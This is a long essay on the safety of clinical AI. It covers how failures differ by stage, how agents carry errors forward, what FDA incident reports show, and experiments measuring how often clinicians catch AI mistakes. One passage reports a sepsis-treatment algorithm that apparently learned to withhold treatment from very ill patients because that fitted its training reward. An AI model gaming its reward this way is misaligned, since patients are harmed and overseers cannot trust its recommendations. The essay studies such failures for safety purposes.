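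Such tests need many cases. The paper suggests, for example, rejecting a model if shared errors occur more than 1.2 times as often as they would if the errors were independent, and treating the audit as too small if the margin of error spans that limit. At the example's error rates, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could collect that many cases with confirmed diagnoses. The hospital would then have to repeat the audit with clinicians who can see the model's output, because the first audit measures only how the clinician and the model judge cases separately.

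### Higher inherent risk, fewer missed strokes

The main objection to this argument is that the most automated arrangement is still far better than the care it would replace. In the table, the AI with no review has the highest inherent risk of the three arrangements that use AI, but it misses 50 strokes, compared with 200 for clinicians without AI.

I think the fair reading is that the objection is correct and the claim about inherent risk survives it, because they compare different things.

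Inherent risk is judged against the same product under closer checking, and net benefit against the care that patients would otherwise get. IMDRF separates the two by characterising the risk first and telling regulators to weigh benefits against it when they assess the device. Under the FDA's sequence, a manufacturer has to justify a risk by the device's benefits only if the risk remains unacceptable after controls and no further control is possible.

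High inherent risk is therefore a reason to demand better evidence and stronger controls, but the product may still be worth using. The evidence matters more when nobody reviews the output. If the AI's miss rate in a new hospital turned out to be 25%, it would miss 250 of 1,000 strokes and do worse than the clinicians, and it could take a long time for anyone to find out.

The totals also don't show which patients gain and which lose. If the AI's misses are independent of the clinicians', both would miss the same 10 strokes. If the AI replaced the clinicians, it would find 190 strokes that they would have missed and miss 40 that they would have found. The net gain of 150 is large, but those 40 patients would have been better off with the clinicians.

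An independent review would save the 40 as well, so a comparison between AI alone and clinicians alone leaves out the best option in the table. But reviewers are expensive, and a stroke patient who waits an hour for one may lose brain tissue.

### Is the review part of the product or a safeguard?

Removing the review raises inherent risk only if the review counts as part of the intended use rather than as a risk control. If it is part of the intended use, the reviewed program has an inherent risk of 10 or 30 missed strokes, compared with 50 for the unreviewed one. If it is a risk control, both programs have an inherent risk of 50 missed strokes, and removing the review raises only the residual risk.

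The official guidance mostly supports the second view. IMDRF treats autonomy as a feature of the device. The FDA asks manufacturers to judge risk before counting safeguards, but in the context of the intended use. The agency uses that judgment to decide how much documentation they should submit, and asks for more if a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury.

In one of its examples, an eye-tracking program that helps assess concussion needs only basic documentation, partly because it is an aid and not a standalone diagnostic. A program that warns critical-care staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs the fuller documentation even though a clinician is involved, because a patient could die or be seriously injured if it fails to raise an alarm. The two conditions also differ in severity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect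 of the clinician's role.

If review counts as part of the intended use, manufacturers can easily make a product look safer by writing in the instructions that a clinician will check every output, whether or not clinicians have time to do it. The FDA partly addresses this in its guidance by telling manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse before they count any controls. That would include a tired doctor signing without reading. The FDA also ranks safety information, such as warnings and training, below design changes and protective measures such as alarms, and an instruction to check every output is closest to a warning.

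One compromise would be to count the reviewer as part of the product, but only at the catch rate the manufacturer can demonstrate with real users. In the stroke example, a manufacturer without such evidence would have to assume that even the reviewed program misses 50 strokes. Measures that improve the review, such as having clinicians record their own reading before they see the AI's, would then count as risk controls.

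## How do failures differ with the task that is automated?

In a real hospital, software can go wrong at any of the four stages of a decision, and the stage largely determines who could notice the error and how long they have. A radiographer can see that a scan is blurred while the patient is still on the table, but a neurologist who receives only a figure for the volume of dead brain tissue can't. The invented stroke example leaves out these differences by counting every AI error as one more missed stroke.

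### Data that are wrong or missing

Staff do not always notice when equipment that gathers data fails. If a scanner stops halfway, they know at once, and the patient loses some time or needs a second scan. Other failures leave data that look usable. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, a summary of a 2023 study of safety reports led by David Lyell and Farah Magrabi, describes a heart ultrasound done with incorrect settings. The images did not show the signs of a leaking mitral valve, so the diagnosis came late, and the patient later died. Nobody knows how much the delay contributed to the death.

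Missing data can be even harder to notice. Suppose software assembles the stroke patient's medication list from the hospital's own records, but a clinic elsewhere prescribed his warfarin. The list shows no blood thinner, so it looks the same as the list of a man who takes none. His wife could easily correct it, but a nurse who trusts the list may not ask her before the infusion starts.

Agents can lose data in a similar way. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that turn a clinician's request into a database query. A mistake in the query can select the wrong patients, and the resulting list looks as tidy as a correct one. IMDRF's prediabetes program hides patients by design, so an error there might go unnoticed until a routine blood test months later.

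### Wrong measurements and incomplete summaries

An analysis error is easiest to catch when the original data are on the same screen. Sonio Detect labels fetal body parts on prenatal ultrasound images. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a February 2026 investigation, one report to the FDA alleged that the program attached labels to the wrong body parts. If that happened, a sonographer could compare the label with the image and correct it immediately. The report to the FDA mentions no injury, and Samsung Medison, which owns the program, said the report does not indicate a safety issue.

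A result on its own is harder to check. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a laboratory system that identifies microbes by comparing a sample with known profiles. Most of the FDA reports about this system concern misidentified microbes. A doctor who receives the wrong name may choose an antibiotic that doesn't work, and the first sign of the error could be that the patient is no better after several days.

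In another of their cases, from 2019, a patient received a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries restrict the blood supply to the heart. The error was discovered only after the patient developed serious chest pain, had another scan and went urgently for cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. HeartFlow attributed the false negative to one of its analysts rather than its software, so even a product that looks fully automated may rely on human analysts.

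An AI-written summary of a patient's record can contain a false statement or leave out something important. Xu and colleagues explain that the task is hard because the agent has to build one timeline from entries that different clinicians wrote over many years, often in shorthand, and because the early signs of a disease may be sparse. A reader can check a false statement against the record, but the only sure way to find an omission is to read the whole record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

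Even a low omission rate adds up over a long record. Suppose ten facts in the stroke patient's record matter to his treatment, and the software has a 97% chance of including each one. If the omissions are unrelated, about 26% of summaries will omit at least one. One of those facts might be an old brain bleed, which could rule out alteplase.

A correct analysis can also mislead someone who takes it as the answer to a different question. Macquarie University describes consumers whose over-the-counter heart monitors showed a "normal sinus rhythm" while they were having a heart attack. A heart can keep a normal rhythm during an attack, and the monitors could not detect attacks. Some users took the reading to mean their hearts were fine and delayed seeking care.

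### Recommendations that are wrong or never arrive

A wrong recommendation should be easier to catch, because the clinician sees it before acting and can compare it with what they know about the patient. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice without checking it enough, makes clinicians less likely to catch the mistake. Following wrong advice is called an error of commission.

An error of omission happens when the software fails to flag a problem and the clinician misses it too. Babic and colleagues describe two reports in which users said the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff follow patients' vital signs and alarms remotely, had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither incident led to a severe outcome. A nurse at the bedside might notice a patient getting worse without an alert, but remote monitoring is most useful when nobody is there.

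Some bad recommendations look reasonable when seen one at a time. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, recount criticism of an algorithm for treating sepsis. It had apparently learned not to treat very ill patients, which fitted the reward its developers had set in training. A doctor might accept one such recommendation for a patient who was already dying, and only someone who compared the advice for many patients would see the pattern.

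People can also follow only part of a recommendation. In one of Macquarie University's examples, a patient received insulin without the carbohydrates that the dosing software had recommended, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low.

### Wrong doses and orders

Once a wrong order takes effect, the first sign may be the patient's reaction, and how soon that appears depends on the treatment. An insulin overdose can lower blood sugar within the hour, which a simple blood test will show, but radiation in the wrong place causes no immediate sensation.

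In one report from the study led by Lyell and Magrabi, a radiotherapy planner working from home, apparently on a laptop with a small screen, moved the target area with an accidental click. Another review of the plan did not catch the change, and the patient received the first treatment in the wrong place. The report describes no adverse consequences. A person made this mistake, but if software had moved the target, the plan would have been the same and the same review would have had to catch it.

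Simple automatic limits, such as the cap on alteplase doses, can stop some action errors, whereas a rule that detects an important fact missing from a summary is much harder to write. But a dose limit checks only the number, so it would allow a correct dose for a patient who should not get the drug at all.

### How an agent carries an error forward

In many of the agents that Xu and colleagues survey, intermediate outputs influence later steps, so one early mistake can affect everything that follows.

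Suppose an agent handles the stroke case from start to finish, using the medication list that omits the man's warfarin. It writes in its summary that he takes no blood thinners. It recommends alteplase, which would be reasonable for a man with a blocked artery who took none, and drafts an order for 63 milligrams, the right dose for his weight. The neurologist checks the recommendation against the summary, and the pharmacist checks the dose against the weight. Both checks pass, even though alteplase could kill him because he takes warfarin.

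The error is hard to see because each step drops some of the information from the step before. The agent found no record of a blood thinner, but in the summary this became a statement that the man takes none. The order contains only a drug, a dose and a route, so the pharmacist can't tell whether anyone looked for warfarin elsewhere. To catch the mistake, somebody needs evidence from outside the chain, such as a conversation with the man's wife or a clotting test, which warfarin would make abnormal.

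The failed *PhysicianBench* run followed the same course from a later starting point, the misread renin result.

Where clinicians check an agent's work can affect how many errors they catch. In a hypothetical example, an agent handles 1,000 patients and makes 20 errors at each stage, all in different patients. If clinicians check the output of every stage, they catch 60% of the errors that begin there. If a clinician checks only the final order, they catch 60% of the errors in the order itself but a smaller share of those that began earlier.

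| Stage where the error began | Errors | Caught by a check at every stage | Caught by a check of the final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Analysis | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Decision | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Action | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 48 | 26 |

When someone checks every stage, 32 errors get through, compared with 54 when they check only the final order. The catch rates are guesses, and four checks take far more time than one. Still, the example suggests that a hospital with little time for checking should not spend all of it on the final order.

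Errors also pass from person to person, and a wrong allergy can stay in a chart for years, but several of the people involved usually meet the patient. An agent has a different advantage, which is that it can reread the entire record before each step. No pharmacist has time to do that. Xu and colleagues also describe TrustEHRAgent, a system that estimates its confidence in an answer and abstains when unsure. Such safeguards would help if the agent could recognise that something was missing. A second agent that rereads the first one's summary would probably repeat the error about warfarin.

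Test scores for agents don't yet show where the checks should go. The best model in *MedAgentBench* completed about 70% of the benchmark's tasks in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and an overall score doesn't show at which stage the failed runs went wrong.

### What the safety reports contain

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred. Lyell, Magrabi and their colleagues searched the database and found 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 involving 25 machine-learning devices. Two researchers classified each report independently and then agreed on a category, with a third helping to settle disagreements.

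About 16% of the reports described harm to a patient, and 66% described a hazard that could have caused harm. In another 4%, somebody intervened in time. Problems with the data going into the device accounted for 82% of the reports, while 11% concerned the device itself, mostly algorithm errors, and 7% concerned how people used it.

The 82% mostly reflects obvious hardware failures, such as a part that broke or a scan that stopped midway, so it is not good evidence that bad data are the main danger of medical AI. Of the 266 reports, 184 concern a single model of mammography machine, and only 15 describe a device that captured erroneous data.

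Patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 reports about problems with use (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 about problems with devices (13%). This could mean that misuse is more dangerous, but it may partly reflect the reporting rules. Manufacturers have to report a serious malfunction even if it hurt nobody, but they may never hear about a user's harmless mistake.

The results also depend on which devices are included. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a list of 823 AI devices. Two products, the microbe identification system and a blood glucose meter sold directly to consumers, account for 594 of the reports (63%), and mammography does not dominate. They caution that a large number of reports doesn't show that a product is unsafe, because the database doesn't record how often people use it and the manufacturer may simply be diligent about reporting.

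Many of the reports are also incomplete or misleading. All 943 lack the location of the event, and 32% lack its date, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general. Two are classified as deaths, but in both, relatives of a glucose meter user had told the company about a death they did not attribute to the meter. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports about AI devices. Of these, 108 were potentially related to AI, and 148 contained too little information to tell.

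The database also misses some events. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons for poor reporting of device problems. Staff may not connect an injury with a device, may not know how to report it, or may work in a place where people don't usually report such events. Babic and colleagues add that if doctors find a triage program useless, they may just ignore it, and nobody files a report.

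Some AI errors don't fit a system of individual reports. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, the program has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be free of the disease. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it overestimates the risk. Babic and colleagues point out that no single case would reveal this kind of error.

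These gaps probably affect some stages more than others. A broken scanner or a wrong dose is an event that someone can describe. But if a summary omits an old diagnosis and the patient does badly, staff may blame the disease. The database therefore can't show that acquisition and analysis failures are rare, or that hardware failures are the most common.

MedTech Dive reports that 60 of the 950 AI devices authorised through November 2024 were linked to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. These are failures of analysis, which made up only a small part of the reports that Lyell and Magrabi's team studied.

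### The TruDi navigation system

Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply it with blood. The TruDi Navigation System helps them track their instruments inside the patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it was adding machine learning to the software.

Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years the system was on the market without AI. After AI was added, the agency received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients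 had strokes after injuries to a major artery, and both have sued.

All of these reports are unconfirmed, and Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system, its AI and any injury.

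Reports rose from about three a year to about 25, but the system may also have become more popular, and nobody can calculate a rate without the number of operations. The lawsuits name the same surgeon in both stroke cases, so the cases are not independent evidence about the device. It is also unclear whether the AI handled the part of the task that allegedly failed. Acclarent described software that identifies anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon, which is different from tracking the tip of an instrument.

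The case does show how little time can pass between stages. If a navigation display shows an instrument in the wrong place, the error is in the analysis, but the surgeon may act on it within seconds. A stroke team that gets a wrong scan reading at least has a chance to look at the scan again.

### One infusion at three degrees of automation

Incident databases mix many products, so they can't show how failures in a single task change with automation. A project in the University of York's programme on autonomous systems compared degrees of automation for one task, giving insulin through a drip in intensive care. The team mapped three arrangements, described in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2020), and borrowed the idea of numbered levels from self-driving cars.

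| | Paper-based care | Level 2 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Doctor fills in a paper chart | Doctor uses an electronic system | Doctor uses an electronic system |
| Checks of patient and drug | Nurse and a second checker | Mostly barcodes and the ward's computer | Barcodes, with no final human confirmation |
| Changes to the infusion rate | Nurse | Nurse | Pump, within fixed limits |

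At Level 5, the pump starts from clinical guidelines, measures the patient's blood sugar continuously and learns how much insulin the patient needs. It must get a professional's permission to go outside the guidelines.

At every level of automation, the main hazards were still that the patient could get too much insulin or too little, but the likely causes shifted from people to technology. Level 2 removes some of the manual double-checking, in which nurses often make mistakes. Level 5 also automates the routine rate changes, but this creates new problems.

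Handover is one new problem. If the patient's blood sugar stops responding, the pump has to detect that it is losing control and pass the task to somebody. Sujan and colleagues ask whether the pump should warn staff before it fails or only afterwards, and whether it should sound an alarm at the bedside or message a doctor elsewhere. An early warning gives the nurse time to prepare, but too many could cause alert fatigue.

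Automation can also prevent useful workarounds. The team found that nurses sometimes give a drug before the doctor has prescribed it, then chase the doctor for the prescription. This breaks the rules but can prevent delays to urgent treatment. A pump that cannot start without an electronic order would prevent this workaround, so the researchers suggest a manual override with reminders to the doctor.

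The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* recommends analysing hazards across the whole clinical pathway. Testing the pump alone would show whether it calculates the right rate, but not whether a nurse could take over from it.

The project's findings are predictions. A small clinical team worked through the process, and the researchers interviewed ten more clinicians, but no patient received insulin from a Level 5 pump. The team expected fewer medication errors overall but did not test this.

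The hardest failure to notice in these scenarios involves a patient with sepsis who needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual. The pump has treated such patients successfully before, but this time it doesn't detect the need. It sounds no alarm because the readings are within its target range. A nurse who had been setting the rate would already have had to think about what this patient needed, but at Level 5 the nurse has to notice that the pump's target range is wrong.

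## How much protection does a clinician's review give?

Researchers have given clinicians software that makes mistakes and counted how many mistakes the clinicians corrected. These experiments provide measured catch rates, whereas the stroke example used an invented one. The experiments used simpler tasks than the insulin pump example, and nobody has tested whether a nurse would notice that the pump had the wrong target range.

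A reviewer can rely on the software too much or too little. Automation bias leads clinicians to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems the software didn't flag (errors of omission), while under-reliance leads them to reject correct advice. A doctor who accepted every output would catch none of the software's errors but would never overrule a correct output. One who ignored the software would get no benefit from it.

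### Missing alerts and false alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. For some patients, the checking software warned about this drug. For others, it flagged a safe drug instead. For the rest, there was no checking software, and the students knew that.

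Without software, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. When the software failed to warn them, they missed it in 78%, so they caught 22% of the software's omissions. False alerts raised the rate at which they withheld the safe drug from 7% without software to 64%.

The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to double-check every time with a drug reference built into the system. Interruptions and longer cases made no significant difference. The students were treating imaginary patients, and few had any training in electronic prescribing, so experienced doctors might do better.

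The same numbers explain why such alerts can still be worth having. If the software warns about a share *a* of the dangerous drugs, the share that students miss is:

8.3% × a + 77.8% × (1 − a)

This is lower than the 49.1% that students miss without software whenever *a* is above about 41%. So if students behaved the same way at every level of accuracy, even fairly poor software would prevent more omissions than it caused. The calculation leaves out false alerts, which would do harm unless they were rare.

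### Radiologists who see wrong AI readings

In the best-known experiment of this kind in radiology, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

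When the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time. Both sets of figures come from reading with AI, so the gap between them combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product, and no patient depended on the result.

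*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment that provides the missing baseline, readers' performance without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they saw the prompts, so the prompts led them to miss nearly half of what they would otherwise have found. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

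### Why checking fails

The effort needed to check the software's answer, which researchers call verification complexity, depends on the task. Human-factors specialists used to think that automation bias occurred only when people were multitasking. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a systematic review, found it in single tasks too, typically when people were making a diagnosis and the software's answer was hard to verify.

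A radiologist can easily verify a mark on a brain scan by looking at that spot. If a program reports that 42 millilitres of brain tissue have died, the radiologist would have to outline the damage slice by slice to confirm it. A language model's diagnosis can be harder still to check, because testing the argument takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this is why AI has helped clinicians more with finding things on images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested that explanation.

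At the extreme, checking takes as long as doing the task. Suppose a doctor needs 15 minutes to read a patient's chart. An AI summary takes 2 minutes to read, and comparing it with the chart takes another 12. The doctor saves only one minute by checking the summary, but 13 minutes by not checking it. *Artificial intelligence in pathology*, a framework for judging AI tools, concludes that a tool that needs this much verification has no net cognitive benefit and only redistributes the work. It adds that a tool with frequent but obvious errors may be more useful than one with rarer, subtle errors.

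Clinicians seem to skip some of the checking. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of clinicians who use generative AI for documentation, respondents reported verifying about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more verified less, and those who had already seen errors verified more. Skipping some checks may be sensible, because an experienced user can concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong. The survey doesn't separate this kind of selective checking from carelessness, and its answers are self-reported.

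Effort is only part of the explanation. The students in the prescribing experiment had a drug reference available and still missed most of the errors that the software missed. Lyell and Magrabi's team also cite studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. The problem also arises when people think the advice comes from a human expert. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

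### Wrong advice from language models

The newer experiments use language models, which answer in fluent text. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

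The physicians with error-free recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed set. Their scores for diagnostic reasoning, which also covered the evidence and next steps, were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

These averages give a rough catch rate. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group must have been right on about 62% of the flawed cases to average 76.1% over all six. The trial's adjusted difference between the groups was larger, at 18.3 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to about 54%. However, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the others did as well as the group with error-free advice, those who consulted it were right on only about 40% to 50% of the flawed cases.

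A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the design with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. The half who also saw cues about the advice's likely accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups received the flawed advice, so the trial did not measure how much harm remained despite the cues.

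In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases with advice from GPT-4. Any errors in the advice were the model's own, not planted by the researchers. Some radiologists saw a single diagnosis, some saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and some saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. A control group had no AI.

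When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw only the diagnosis gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying text was accurate. Those who also saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30% of cases. Those who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses gave the top-ranked wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases. This is surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Perhaps radiologists who see a ranked list get the impression that somebody has already weighed the alternatives.

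A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may still choose another wrong one, so Spitzer's figures are an upper limit on the catch rate.

| Reviewers and the software's mistake | Right despite the mistake | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students, no alert for a dangerous drug | 22% | 51% without software |
| Medical students, false alert for a safe drug | 36% | 93% without software |
| Radiologists, wrong mammogram rating | 20% to 46%, by experience | about 80% with correct advice |
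| Breast-screening readers, missed cancer | 39% | 71% without AI |
| AI-trained physicians, wrong diagnosis | about 54% to 62% (estimated) | 90.5% with error-free advice |
| Radiologists, wrong single diagnosis | at most 69% to 75% | – |
| Radiologists, wrong diagnosis at the top of a list | at most 20% to 37% | – |

These tasks differ too much for an average catch rate to be meaningful, but every rate is below the 80% that the stroke example used for independent reviewers.

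### Experience, training and explanations

Experience helps, but it isn't clear how much. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, but still misjudged over half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a larger benefit. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on scans of the brain's blood vessels. When the AI marked a harmless feature, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan normal fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. But each group supplied only 30 readings, so a few different judgments would have changed these percentages noticeably.

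A 20-hour training course did not fully protect the Pakistani physicians from wrong advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped a good deal or not at all.

Regulators and developers often hope that explanations will let clinicians spot the AI's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to have caused a patient's breathing failure. They saw some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model's predictions, and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

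Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the chest X-ray that most affected the prediction. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article about the study, Malcom and Smith note that the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap could have concluded that the model was judging age instead of lung disease.

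| Advice | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and that difference could be due to chance. These figures are averages over three diagnoses, some of which a biased model can still get right, so they can't be converted into the share of the model's errors that clinicians caught. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result when the AI's advice was mostly good. AI raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

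Heatmaps may be a poor test of whether explanations help in general. Software computes them after the prediction, and Sánchez notes that they only approximate what the model did. Different methods can also give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, according to Sánchez. Written reasoning looked better in Spitzer's experiment, where radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis from the AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors.

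That conclusion seems too strong. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as without it (25% to 31%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%). Among cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. More accurate advice could therefore explain at least part of the improvement.

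Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide to whether AI has misled them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites an experiment with difficult eye cases in which clinicians became more confident after using a conversational AI, even when it had led them from a right answer to a wrong one. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 study of 185 medical students, AI improved the accuracy of 65 students and worsened that of 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the other students did, but they didn't appear to know whether that influence had helped.

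### When doctors reject correct advice

A trial in Indonesia gives the clearest measurement of under-reliance (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*). In the trial, 102 doctors each estimated the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke for nine invented patients and decided on treatment. They had no decision support for three of the patients, a standard risk calculator for another three, and an "AI" calculator that also took account of factors such as family history for the other three.

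The AI was a mock-up. A general practitioner had written its advice, and three cardiologists had corrected it, so the advice was as accurate as the experts could make it. The doctors knew the tool only as "Risk Calculator 2".

| | No support | Standard calculator | AI mock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct risk level | 44.1% | 45.8% | 70.9% |
| Correct statin prescription | 35.3% | 60.5% | 64.4% |
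| Correct aspirin decision | 67.3% | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Correct referral decision | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.2% |

With the AI mock-up, the doctors correctly classified about one more patient in every four and took about nine seconds less per case. But even with the right answer on the screen, they got the risk level wrong for 29% of patients. Some complained that the tool gave a risk category without listing the patient's risk factors, so they couldn't tell why it disagreed with them. Susanto and colleagues suggest adding explanations, but the results with heatmaps make it uncertain how much that would help.

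Doctors also had to decide whether to refer the patient for advanced tests at a facility one to three hours away. The share who decided correctly fell from 65.0% to 57.2% with the AI mock-up. The difference across all three conditions was statistically significant, but no difference between any two of them was, so the fall may be due to chance. If it was real, the doctors may have paid less attention to referral because the mock-up gave no advice about it, which would be a kind of omission error. The trial could not establish the reason.

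The experts who corrected the AI's advice also reviewed the answer key, so the advice was bound to match the key. The size of the improvement is therefore weak evidence of what a real model would achieve. The 29% is more informative because it shows how often doctors reject advice even when it is right.

### Does a clinician plus AI beat AI alone?

Review improves on the AI's own accuracy only if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *c* the catch rate and *o* the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrules. The accuracy after review is:

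a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

This is higher than *a* only when *a* is below c / (c + o). Two of the experiments measured both rates in the same people, so we can calculate from them the AI accuracy above which review would do more harm than good.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Correct advice rejected | Review helps only if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students, dangerous drugs | 22% | 8% | 73% |
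| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 19% | 57% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 72% |

For the students, "accuracy" means the share of dangerous drugs that trigger an alert. The AI mock-up never gave the Indonesian doctors wrong advice, so how often they would have caught it is unknown. But if they rejected 29% of correct advice, their review would not have improved on an AI that was right more than about 78% of the time, even if they had caught every error.

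These thresholds come from experiments in which the advice was often wrong or the doctors had no reason to trust it. Clinicians who knew that a tool was right 95% of the time would probably overrule it less. The formula also counts every mistake equally, but catching one lethal dose could be worth several unnecessary changes to harmless orders. A radiologist who picks the neighbouring category on a mammogram scale may not change what happens to the patient.

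*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform people alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments had appeared by mid-2023, so few involved language models as capable as today's.

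In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians using it may have asked it poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation.

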